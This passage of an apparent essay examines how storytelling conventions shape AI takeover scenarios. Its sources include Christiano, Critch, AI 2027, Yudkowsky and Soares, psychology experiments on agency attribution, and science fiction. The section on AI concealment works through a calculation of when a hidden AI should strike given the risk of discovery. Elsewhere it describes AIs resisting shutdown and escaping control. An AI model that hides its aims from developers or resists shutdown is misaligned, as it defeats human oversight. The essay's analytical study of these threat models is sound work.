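Institutions do appear in Gwern's story. An earlier disaster with an AI called FluttershAI has led to an international agreement with a reporting threshold, and the fatal experiment is small enough to fall below it. The agreement explains why nobody was watching and then plays almost no further part. Earlier failures can serve as background, but a thriller has little room for ordinary ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives an example in which a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In a story, the shutdown would end the plot almost as soon as it began. In reality there might be a hundred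 such incidents. Laboratories would learn something from each, but they would perhaps also be left with the systems that were better at not getting caught.

### Factories, experiments and front men

Critics of takeover scenarios object that the stories skip the slow, physical part of the work. They point out that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years with no clear acceleration in scientific progress, which suggests that adding more researchers, human or artificial, may not help as much as the stories imply. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed human Go players after about a day of playing against itself, but scientific research can't be done the same way because its results have to come from observing the physical world.

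Production is also slow. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A new weapon requires special materials, precise manufacturing, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work. Even an AI that ignored safety would need the tests to make a weapon that works the first time.

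An AI also needs people to do things for it, and the critics doubt that text and video would inspire the loyalty that successful leaders have won in person. A human front man could help, but the AI would then depend on him. If it relied on money instead, governments could freeze its accounts. The critics say scenario writers should explain how an AI would get past these obstacles, but they don't claim that any of them is insurmountable.

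These are reasonable demands, although the examples don't prove as much as they seem to. The F-35 shows how long development took a large organisation of human engineers with a government customer. AI systems that think and communicate much faster could shorten the design work, though they would still have to wait for metal parts and test flights. Papers are a poor measure of discovery, and later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones. In many industries, costs fall fairly predictably as investment accumulates, so additional effort does achieve something. Forecasters have not settled how much AI could speed up progress, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both the view that fundamental constraints will limit the pace of improvement, whatever AI contributes to research, and the view that automated research could compress years of progress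 into months or weeks. It adds that data on how far AI can automate AI research remain limited.

The objection applies most strongly to the end of Gwern's story, where new technology appears within weeks. Tegmark partly answers it by having hired engineers spend two years learning to build what Prometheus describes in its research reports. Sable keeps people alive because it cannot yet run the power stations and data centres without them. Adding the missing logistics would make most of these takeovers slower and give more people a chance to notice them. Some might become slow takeovers by one concealed system, which writers have rarely tried.

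### When an AI has reason to hide

Concealment also follows from an argument that has nothing to do with suspense. Suppose an AI wants something its developers would not allow, and it understands that they could and would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. If it also cares enough about later results to wait for them, it has a reason to behave well for now. Part two of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* relies on this reasoning without a heist plot, since its many systems have no box to break out of and no deadline.

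The argument fails if any one of its conditions is false. An AI on which everyone already depends may not need to hide, because switching it off would do people too much harm. In a similar case that Sotala describes, a company's AI officially only gives advice, but the advice has always been right and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Developers might also release an AI deliberately, to keep up with competitors or because they trust it. The AI could still have secret aims in these cases, but it would not need to escape.

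Even an AI that hides need not wait for certain victory. Sotala points out that if two systems could each take over given enough time, each has a reason to act before the other does. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt would succeed at a given time, and *s* the chance that nobody has discovered or overtaken the AI before then. Its overall chance of winning is

*p* × *s*.

Waiting raises *p* and lowers *s*. Suppose *p* is 10 percent now, 50 percent after one year and 90 percent after three. If the yearly risk of discovery or defeat by a rival is 5 percent, waiting three years gives

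0.9 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.77,

which is better than acting after one year (0.475) or now (0.10). If the yearly risk is 60 percent, waiting three years gives only

0.9 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.06,

and the best of the three options is to act after one year, with an overall chance of 0.2. Half the attempts made at that point would fail.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the patient, flawless strike of the classic plot depends on the AI being fairly safe from discovery and competition. When many AIs compete, the same reasoning leads them to strike early and badly prepared. In Sotala's scenario "The wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems turn against people despite poor odds because they expect a stronger one to appear soon, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He suggests the term "major strategic advantage" for the power to cause at least ten million deaths, which an AI could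 have without being able to take over the world.

| Feature | What the argument for hiding supports | What the plot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Required while people can still stop the AI | Suspense |
| Escape | Not required if people release the AI or depend on it | A turning point, and someone to blame for a lapse |
| One system | Not required, since many systems could hide | A small cast and a single villain |
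| Speed | Depends on the risk of discovery, and low risk favours waiting | A deadline |
| Success at the first attempt | Likely only if the AI can afford to wait | A reveal that surprises everyone |
| Human incompetence | Requires people to miss the AI's aims | A mistake at the decisive moment |

Concealment is therefore weak evidence that storytelling has shaped the literature, since authors who followed only the argument for hiding would write about it too. Speed and the focus on a single AI are harder to judge. The argument for hiding doesn't require either, but the argument for an intelligence explosion may justify both if each improvement speeds up the next enough for the first AI to leave the rest behind. Neither argument explains why failed takeover attempts are so rare in these stories, and an author who believed in a fast takeoff by a single AI could still include a few.

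## Why one scheming AI is easier to write about than a diffuse failure

A heist plot needs someone to carry out the heist. Outside fiction, people also tend to look for someone behind an event, particularly a bad one, and this habit favours takeover stories with a clear villain. A diffuse failure has causes and victims but no villain, so a writer has to make readers care in some other way.

### Seeing someone behind the harm

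In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short animated film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living beings, usually people, who fought, chased one another and hid.

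People look for agents more readily when something goes wrong. The psychologist Carey Morewedge tested this in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). In one experiment, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. They more often believed their partner was a person rather than a computer after an unusually mean offer than after an unusually generous one, even when the human partners had no money at stake. In two further experiments, people gambled and then judged whether an impartial participant had influenced the result. They suspected influence more often after losing than after winning, although they knew both were equally likely.

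In Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, Morewedge uses the Boston Red Sox as an everyday example. Fans blamed a curse for the baseball team's 86 years without a championship but credited the players when it won in 2004 and 2007. He thought people find it more satisfying to blame someone else for a misfortune than to blame themselves or chance.

Saving face may not be the whole explanation, because infants seem to have a similar bias. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed 40 six-month-olds a puppet horse struggling to open a box. Half saw a mechanical claw help lift the lid, and half saw it push the lid shut. All the infants then watched the claw repeatedly grasp one of two toys. The psychologists swapped the toys' positions and timed how long the infants looked when the claw reached for the other toy. Infants look longer when something they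 regard as having a goal seems to change it. Only those who had seen the claw shut the box treated it as having a goal. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the psychologists had added eight infants after finding a borderline difference among the first 32, which makes a false positive more likely.

None of these participants was writing a story. But people who write takeover scenarios often start from a terrible outcome and work back to a cause, which puts them in roughly the same position as a gambler who has just lost. If the bias carries over, they will think of a culprit sooner than a process.

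People who look for an agent behind a bad outcome won't necessarily blame an AI. In the ultimatum game, the computer was the impersonal alternative to a human, and a stingy offer made people suspect a human. Someone with the same bias might blame an AI catastrophe on a chief executive or a foreign government. However, Hamlin and Baron cite earlier work in which adults attributed more agency to computers that malfunctioned more often, and an AI that talks and makes plans resembles a person more than those computers did.

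### A villain and a victim

A villain also helps readers see that something wrong has happened. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, argue that people judge wrongdoing by a mental template of two minds, an agent who intends something and a victim who suffers. If one is missing, people tend to supply it. In an experiment from *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010), people read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water suddenly rose. The flood either drowned the family or only ruined their lunch, and in some versions a malicious dam worker had caused it. Readers held God most responsible when the family died and the story had no human culprit.

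Takeover by a scheming AI fits the template well, because the AI intends the harm and humanity suffers it. In a diffuse failure, nobody intends the loss of control, and for many years nobody may seem to suffer from it, since people can become richer and healthier while their decisions matter less.

A diffuse failure is also harder to write about when the people who cause the harm are among its victims. *Moral typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) reports seven studies which found that people see those who do good or evil as less vulnerable to having it done to them, and see those who receive it as less capable of doing it. A manager who replaces a department with AI, and later loses her own job and any say over the company, both causes harm and suffers it, and a reader may want to know whether she is the culprit or the victim. An AI villain avoids this problem. If typecasting extends to machines,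 it may also help explain why so few stories give the villain serious weaknesses.

Readers may also need little persuasion that an AI character is scheming. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* reports an experiment in which 323 people read short fictional stories. They expected the protagonists to act on their worst motive, and to choose a worse course of action than the readers themselves would have preferred. If an author gives an AI one helpful motive and one sinister one, readers will probably expect it to act on the sinister one.

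### Failures without a mastermind

Christiano began *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) with the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, a sudden takeover by one powerful, malicious system. He said that failure would probably not look like that and offered an alternative.

In part one of the essay, society drifts towards measurable goals because trial and error works best on them. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true.

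In Christiano's later *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, people notice problems and patch them. When a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and gets an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it, people respond with better monitoring and penalties for collusion. These work for a while and make everyone feel safer, but more capable systems find ways around them. By the time people want a thorough reform, they may face opposition from millions of systems, each pursuing some simple target.

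Part two contains systems that seek power, but no mastermind. A natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, which makes the disruption worse. Other systems then face situations unlike their training and fail as well, until people can no longer regain control. Christiano told one reader that he wanted to describe failure under something close to business as usual. People who doubted a fast takeoff could then reject that part of the usual story without rejecting the risk.

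Listeners can still turn Christiano's scenarios back into stories about characters. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely risk involved a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. An audience member asked whether he was picturing very smart little green men, plugged into phones and car factories, who eventually turn ugly. Christiano called this a reasonable mental image, depending on what one associates with little green men.

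In 2021 Critch went further and described the dangers of what he called "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to much the same outcome whoever carries them out. In his Production Web, companies start by buying software that does part of a manager's job. The companies that automate most grow fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually the humans nominally in charge can't tell whether the companies are serving them or merely appeasing them. If a board insisted on slowing down, its company would lose business to faster competitors. Critch also wrote a version with the same ending in which automation begins with engineering instead of management.

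A sceptic could reply that the AI is still at fault. If each company's system were really trying to help its owners, it would warn them that the economy was about to use up their drinking water. Critch's argument depends on that warning not being enough, and competition may explain why it wouldn't be. Every board could believe the warning and still expect its rivals to carry on. If they did, stopping alone would ruin the company without saving the water.

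*Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work and cooperation to function. If AI can replace people in most roles, that second reason disappears.

- In the economy, companies need workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend on what they want. If AI does most of the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and human preferences have less influence on what companies produce.
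- In culture, ideas have so far needed people to think of them and pass them on, which has limited the spread of ideas that ruin the people who hold them. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves and to people much faster, with less human selection along the way.
- The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines has less reason to listen to citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do now.

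These changes can reinforce one another. Citizens who lose economic power would normally ask the state to intervene, but the state may depend on automated companies for revenue. Companies can also pay for political influence and for media that make the new arrangements seem fair. No AI has to deceive anyone, and each decision to use AI may be sensible for the person who makes it. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence and possibly go extinct as a result.

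One weakness of the argument is that somebody owns the AI systems. If the systems obey their owners, power might pass to a small group of people, which would be alarming but would not be an AI takeover. For AI to take over, the owners would have to lose control as well, perhaps because competition forces them to accept their systems' advice or because they no longer understand what they own.

### Making slow damage visible

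Critch's idea is awkward for a novelist because, if the process leads to the same outcome whoever carries it out, almost nothing any character does will change the ending. Fiction about fate has the same difficulty, but Oedipus's fate is specific to him, whereas in Production Web a different manager would have signed the same contract.

Explaining his approach to the short story *A Disneyland Without Children*, L Rudolf L said that fiction contained strikingly few concrete descriptions of realistic AI catastrophes, and that the exceptions he knew, including Gwern's Clippy story, were about fast takeoffs and direct takeover. He wrote that slower catastrophes made up a large part of many people's estimated risk "despite being less cinematic". He parodied the obvious way to write about one with a sentence about actors whose local incentives keep pushing them towards a collective loss of control,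 then pretended to fall asleep.

Bostrom had used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody left to benefit from them. L Rudolf L's solution was a similar image, an economic wonderland that becomes more distorted as it grows, until it produces limitless but perverted plenty in a grey, dead world. This let him show the result of a slow process without inventing a villain. He was fairly happy with the story, though he thought it was too long.

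Readers questioned the economics of the story. Today's economy exists largely to supply people, so it isn't obvious who would buy its output once they are gone. Machines could buy from other machines, but the author then has to explain why the first machine in the chain buys anything. L Rudolf L welcomed these questions and thought the subject was neglected. An escape plot can avoid them because the villain's goal explains what the factories are for.

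His account is direct evidence that at least one author saw a mismatch between what people feared and what they wrote about. But he inferred the reasons for other authors' choices, and some may have thought a fast takeover more likely.

Environmental writers have faced a similar problem for decades. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon defined slow violence as destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, spread across time and space, so people usually don't regard it as violence. His examples include toxic waste, deforestation and the long aftermath of war. He asked how writers could turn disasters that "star nobody" into stories urgent enough to make people act.

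A writer can make a diffuse failure concrete by showing what it does to one person. The narrator of Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People*, set in a fictional city modelled on Bhopal, walks on all fours because poison from a chemical factory disaster years earlier twisted his spine. A story about gradual disempowerment could similarly follow one official over several years. At first she makes decisions, later she approves whatever appears on her screen, and eventually nobody asks for her approval.

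Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) opens with a fable about an American town where the birds fall silent and people begin to die. Carson then admits that the town does not exist, but says that each of its misfortunes had happened somewhere. The fable compresses harms from different places and times into the story of one town. An AI scenario can use the same method, though not all of its events have happened yet. Compression also removes the slowness that made the danger easy to miss.

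Other writers give their characters an opponent who is responsible for the harm. In Sinha's novel, the survivors go through the courts to pursue the factory's American owner, which they call the Kampani. This helps readers, and it may be accurate for industrial pollution, because a particular company often did make the decisions. It would be misleading in a story about a process that would continue without any one company. An author might avoid this by letting the campaigners win their case and then showing a competitor take over the company's customers.

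### When one agent is the right model

A single agent may still be an accurate model of the danger. Companies train AI systems to pursue goals over many steps because customers will pay for a system that can finish a job without constant instruction. A capable system of this kind may have something close to a plan, and describing it as an agent could be the best way to predict what it will do. Academic writers who use human-like language about AI may be doing so deliberately. Even the systems in part one of Christiano's essay are highly agentic, though no single agent directs the rest.

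Many systems might also behave like one. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of one model, all with the same unwanted goal of filling the world with data centres. Each copy can help the others without negotiating, because it doesn't matter which copy builds the next data centre. An author could write all the copies as one character and lose very little.

Treating all copies of a system as one AI works less well if their goals refer to themselves. If two copies each want to keep themselves running, their goals conflict when there is only enough hardware for one. Copies can also receive different instructions, learn different facts or work for rival companies. Whether they would act together therefore depends partly on how developers train and use them, and authors cannot settle this by calling them all "the AI".

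A bias towards seeing agents could even be useful. Hamlin and Baron point out that someone who mistakes a garden hose for a snake may ruin the lawn, while someone who mistakes a snake for a hose may die. By the same reasoning, perhaps people should take a possible schemer seriously before they have much evidence. But AI failures that involve no schemer may be dangerous too. Tests for hidden goals would not necessarily reveal that a government no longer needs its citizens, and a society whose AIs passed all of those tests might relax at the wrong time.

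### The audience for diffuse failure

Diffuse failure has attracted much more attention since *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025. Researchers now debate it under its own name, and both the International AI Safety Report and CBS News have covered it. This attention shows that people can take an interest in dangers without a villain. The psychological experiments measured tendencies, which a good argument can overcome, especially among people whose job is to think about AI risk.

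The preference for a villain may affect a text's form more than its subject. In the comparison of thirteen scenarios, the four slow, multipolar and open ones come mainly from essays and papers. The five fast, unipolar and concealed ones include four full narratives, each with a named AI (Clippy, Clymer's U3, Agent-4 and Sable). Specialists evidently find diffuse failure plausible enough to analyse, but they seldom turn it into a story with characters. The plausibility explanation doesn't easily account for that difference. But thirteen texts are a small sample, and people who study institutions may prefer to write papers whatever their subject.

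## The pull toward decisive endings

Besides having no villain, a diffuse failure often has no clear ending. People may lose a little influence each year for decades, with no single day that decides the outcome. The best-known takeover stories do have clear endings, and six of the thirteen scenarios in the earlier comparison end in human extinction.

### What makes a story feel finished

The literary critic Frank Kermode argued in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967) that people live in the middle of history, unable to see its beginning or end, and invent endings to make sense of the middle. One of his examples was a clock, which repeats the same sound, but people hear "tick-tock", as though each pair of sounds had a beginning and an end. Kermode thought plots organise time in a similar way, and that the biblical apocalypse does so for the whole of history.

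In *Narrative Closure* (2007), the philosopher Noël Carroll argued that a story feels finished once it has answered the questions it made readers care about most. A detective story can leave the butler's debts unexplained, but it has to explain the murder. Carroll didn't think every narrative has closure. Soap operas, for example, run for decades because they keep raising new questions.

A takeover story usually makes readers wonder whether people will survive and who will run the world afterwards. Extinction, permanent rule by an AI, and a rescue that removes the danger for good all settle both questions. Other outcomes leave something open. In a stalemate, either side might still win. If an AI controls the electricity grid but not the army, readers will want to know what happens next. A reversal, in which people shut the AI down, looks more like an ending, but they still know how to build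 another, so the author has to explain why a takeover won't happen again. If people keep patching one failure after another, the story may never have a main question to settle.

A forecast can stop at any date without resolving the events it describes. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, stops when it reaches 2026, with neither a takeover nor a rescue. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with others four years later, has two decisive endings.

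### Apocalypse as a template

Some scholars trace decisive AI futures to religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same elements in both, including dissatisfaction with the present world, an expectation that a perfect one will soon replace it, and new bodies for those who enter it. In the AI version, people copy their minds into machines and escape death.

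In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes found that thinking about technology includes secular forms of millennialism, the belief that a perfect age is coming. In some, catastrophe comes first and only an outside power can save people, while in others people build the new age by their own efforts. Hughes warned that these beliefs can make people too hopeful, too gloomy or too passive, though he thought they could also move people to act against real dangers.

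The comparison to an apocalypse suits the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* better than it suits extinction stories. The slowdown ending has a time of danger, a narrow escape and, in the AI Futures Project's summary, rockets launching as "a new age dawns". Extinction stories are a worse match because an apocalypse normally saves the righteous, while nobody is saved in the Sable story, and because Geraci was mostly writing about hopes.

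A forecast is not false just because it resembles an apocalypse or a film. People who warned about nuclear war also described the world ending in fire, and the bombs were real. The apocalyptic template is also loose enough to fit almost any story with a crisis and a resolution. Counting failed prophecies does not settle the question either, because nobody would be left to record a successful prediction of human extinction.

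An ending borrowed from religion would be weak evidence about the future, as would a plot borrowed from films. But to show that authors borrowed the ending, a critic needs evidence of how they reached their conclusions.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* splits in late 2027, when a committee of executives and officials must decide what to do about Agent-4, which researchers suspect of working against them.

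In the race ending, the company carries on, and its AI uses the competition with China as an excuse for ever wider deployment. The AI gains so much influence over the American government that officials are very unlikely to shut it down. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a bioweapon and sends probes to colonise space.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with Safer-1, which is also misaligned but reasons in English, so it cannot plot unnoticed. By January 2028, they have used Safer-1 to develop an aligned successor. The committee eventually gains control of humanity's future. The United States gives China's misaligned AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

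The AI Futures Project has described this ending in different ways. *Our first project*, the post that launched the scenario, called it "utopia (sort of)". The introduction to *AI 2040* says the project had predicted either extinction or an "irreversible concentration of power". The labels differ on how good the outcome is, but either way it is hard to undo.

Several less final outcomes appear only briefly in the slowdown ending. For about two months, people get useful work from an AI that has the wrong goals but cannot act on them, a situation that a story could sustain for thirty years. In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspection body, but their governments choose none of them. Neither ending shows rival AIs holding each other in check for long, or people losing control and later regaining it.

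Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending and explored many other branches. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They chose the outcome of the slowdown ending in advance, to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. Kokotajlo has since admitted a flaw in the slowdown ending. In his comments on the competing-AIs scenario, published by the AI Futures Project, he wrote that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, and that it would probably have resisted. A wish for a clean ending would produce this kind of flaw, though it may not have caused this one.

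Some evidence also suggests that a cautious middle period would be short. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo polled an audience of about a hundred people, about 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, which would allow a one-month slowdown. This was only a show of hands, but it came from people with some knowledge of how such companies behave.

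Qubit also reports that members of the project put the chance of misaligned AI causing human extinction at 10 to 30 percent. The race ending therefore shows an outcome they consider less likely than not, though readers who remember only that ending may think it is what the members expect.

The project's later scenarios are less tidy. In Steven Veld's story about competing AIs, the misaligned systems estimate their chance of takeover at only 10 percent and settle for a compromise that permanently divides up space.

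*AI 2040*, which is a recommendation instead of a forecast, includes the long middle period that the original endings lacked. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments deliberately enter a standoff of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which, as with nuclear deterrence, attacking the other side's computing hardware would lead to the destruction of the attacker's own. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

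### Many routes and one endpoint

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the idea that the Sable story ends in extinction because extinction makes a good ending. They think the route is arbitrary and the endpoint is not. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they chose the plot because it was plausible and easy to write. They set it close to the present because a later setting would have required more invented technology. They also sketch three other ways such a story could start:

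- A breakthrough in learning or long-term memory makes AI much more generally intelligent.
- Progress stalls for years and people decide that the bubble has burst, until researchers find a better algorithm.
- There is no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy and people patch its faults, which mostly works until, one ordinary Tuesday, the systems become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

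They expect all of these to end in the same way, just as someone playing chess against a far stronger program can predict the loss without predicting the moves. They concede that storytelling shaped how their story reaches that ending. They describe it as "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the real future would be full of odd details that readers would find confusing and hard to believe.

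Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence, and list every route that events could then take, so that exactly one of them happens. If *rᵢ* is the probability of route *i*, and *eᵢ* is the probability that this route ends in extinction, then

P(extinction) = *r₁e₁* + *r₂e₂* + … + *rₙeₙ*.

If every *e* is at least 0.95, so is the total, however the probability is divided among the routes. A critic who shows that Sable's escape is unlikely has only moved probability to other routes. But now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that people muddle through in a way that leads to extinction only 10 percent of the time. The total falls to

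0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61.

The reply therefore works only if no likely route is much safer than the rest. Stories cannot show this. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of their book. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

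In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) deny that the book's arguments support its conclusion. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and wrote the essay to answer people who say their work will destroy the world. They call the conclusion "eschatological", meaning that it concerns the end of the world, and object that it leaves no room for partial solutions or muddling through.

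Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that engineers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can defeat humanity, when people can still correct mistakes, and a time after, when they cannot. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Nobody can simply switch off Microsoft, for example, but it cannot conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through this range gradually while people find and fix problems, as they say OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

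The book had already answered a version of this objection with an analogy about people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons. How slowly the dragons grow makes little difference, because once grown they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues point out that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. The story about an ordinary Tuesday makes the same argument without the analogy. It allows for years of successful repairs and claims only that they will stop working at some threshold.

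Both sides would therefore expect a record of successful repairs for now, which gives some support to the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. If an AI seized a country's ports and people took them back, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the threshold still lay ahead. They might be right, and anyone who warns of an irreversible event has this difficulty. It would be more informative to learn whether hidden faults become harder to find as systems become more capable.

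The two sides could also both be partly right, over different periods. Suppose a world that is muddling through has a 1 percent chance each year of reaching some irreversible outcome, good or bad. The chance that it is still muddling through after 50 years is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

but after 500 years it is below 1 percent. Nearly every path has a decisive ending, yet about three in five realistic stories set over the next fifty years would finish without one. If the yearly chance is 30 percent, fewer than 3 percent of these worlds are still muddling through after ten years. An author who expects very fast progress therefore has a good reason to write a decisive ending, while one who expects slow progress needs some other reason to put it so soon.

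### Irreversible by definition

Authors may also choose irreversible endings because they set out to study existential risk, which Bostrom (2002) defined as a risk that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Under both definitions, a disaster doesn't count if humanity recovers from it, however many people it kills.

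An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so any scenario that depicts one must end that way. Suppose a hundred researchers each imagine an AI takeover, and in sixty of their scenarios people eventually regain control. If the researchers publish only the existential catastrophes, readers will see forty scenarios, all with permanent outcomes. This can happen even if none of the researchers care about plot, and readers can't infer from the published scenarios how often people would recover.

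*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises this definition for excluding genocides, world wars and every other catastrophe in recorded history. It also argues that Bostrom looks mainly for quick and dramatic risks and neglects slower harms, such as environmental damage that falls on the poor. Many researchers have since moved to the broader category of global catastrophic risks, which includes disasters that humanity could recover from. A takeover that people reverse after several years could fit this category, so the older definition cannot fully explain why such stories are rare.

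An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, but it can be slow and undramatic. Bostrom's types include "crunches", in which civilisation survives but never develops much further, and "whimpers", in which it develops but gradually loses things that people value. A world that stagnates for ever under cautious AI administrators could qualify, but it would give a novelist little drama to work with.

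If the definition were the only influence, such endings should be as common in narratives as in papers, but none of the four full narratives compared earlier has one. Four texts are weak evidence, but the definition seems to explain why the endings are permanent better than why they are so sudden.

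## Conventions inherited from science fiction

Science fiction depicted machines suddenly turning on people long before researchers wrote takeover scenarios, and critics often dismiss the scenarios as disguised science fiction. The two do resemble each other, though less closely than they appear to. Researchers may have imitated the fiction, or novelists and researchers may have noticed the same danger independently.

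### From *R.U.R.* to the Entity

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and much of the standard plot. A factory makes artificial workers, who rebel and kill every human but one. The robots have no central mind, however, and Čapek spends much of the play on how people got into this position. Governments buy robots as soldiers, and people stop having children. One of the company's managers protests that demand determined how many robots they made, an explanation that would also fit Critch's Production Web scenario.

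In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a link to it, and launches missiles when the two governments cut the link. The machines then merge into a single mind, which announces that it will rule the world for the world's own good. The humans do the secret plotting, because Colossus already has the missiles and has no need to hide its aims. The film depicts a fast takeover by one system that is open about its aims, a combination that appears in none of the thirteen scenarios compared earlier.

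HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it, but it never tries to rule anything beyond the ship. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet starts a war of extermination against humanity. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and when its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war.

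More recent films come closer to the escape plot. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot manipulates a visitor into helping her escape from a locked house. The Entity, the AI in the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025, hides in computer networks and seizes nuclear arsenals while governments compete to control it.

None of these films has the whole plot of *AI 2027* or the Sable story. Colossus and Skynet act almost as soon as they can, without months of secret preparation. People also tend to win in the films. An astronaut shuts HAL down, Skynet is losing its war when it sends a killer back in time, and the heroes trap the Entity. In the published scenarios, people almost never regain control, so the scenario writers did not simply copy Hollywood's endings.

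### Surveys of the genre

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope AI will let them live much longer, and fear losing their identity in the process.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming obsolete.
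- They hope AI will satisfy their desires, and fear that humans will no longer need one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the AI will rise up against them.

Takeover by a scheming AI belongs to the last pair, but the fear of obsolescence is close to gradual disempowerment. Fiction about obsolescence is also old. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and depend on a machine for everything, until it breaks down and they die. The machine has no plan and no ill will toward anyone.

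In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues statistically compared 115 fictional AI systems on nine characteristics. The systems fell into four groups: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. They differed mainly in intelligence and likeness to humans. The researchers chose the systems with the help of critics and writers, partly for variety, so the size of each group is weak evidence of how often readers meet that kind of AI.

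Science fiction therefore contains more kinds of story than the takeover scenarios use. If it narrowed the scenarios, it probably did so through a few famous films. Both surveys also have limited coverage. The works Cave and Dihal surveyed come largely from the English-speaking West, and other traditions may have other conventions.

### What researchers took from fiction

For *What AI Researchers Read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed a small group of AI researchers about their leisure reading. Some connected fiction with their choice of career, their thinking about ethics, or how they explained their work to the public. These accounts are first-hand but depend on memory, and the people who build AI and the people who write takeover scenarios are mostly different.

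A few direct links between science fiction and writing about AI are documented. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper, where he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Stanley Kubrick later consulted him on *2001*, so influence ran in both directions.

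In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge cited Good and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that science-fiction authors had felt the effect first, because those who tried to imagine the future realistically ran into an "opaque wall". This is a novelist's explanation for why stories stop soon after superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky has said he decided what to work on when he read Vinge as a teenager.

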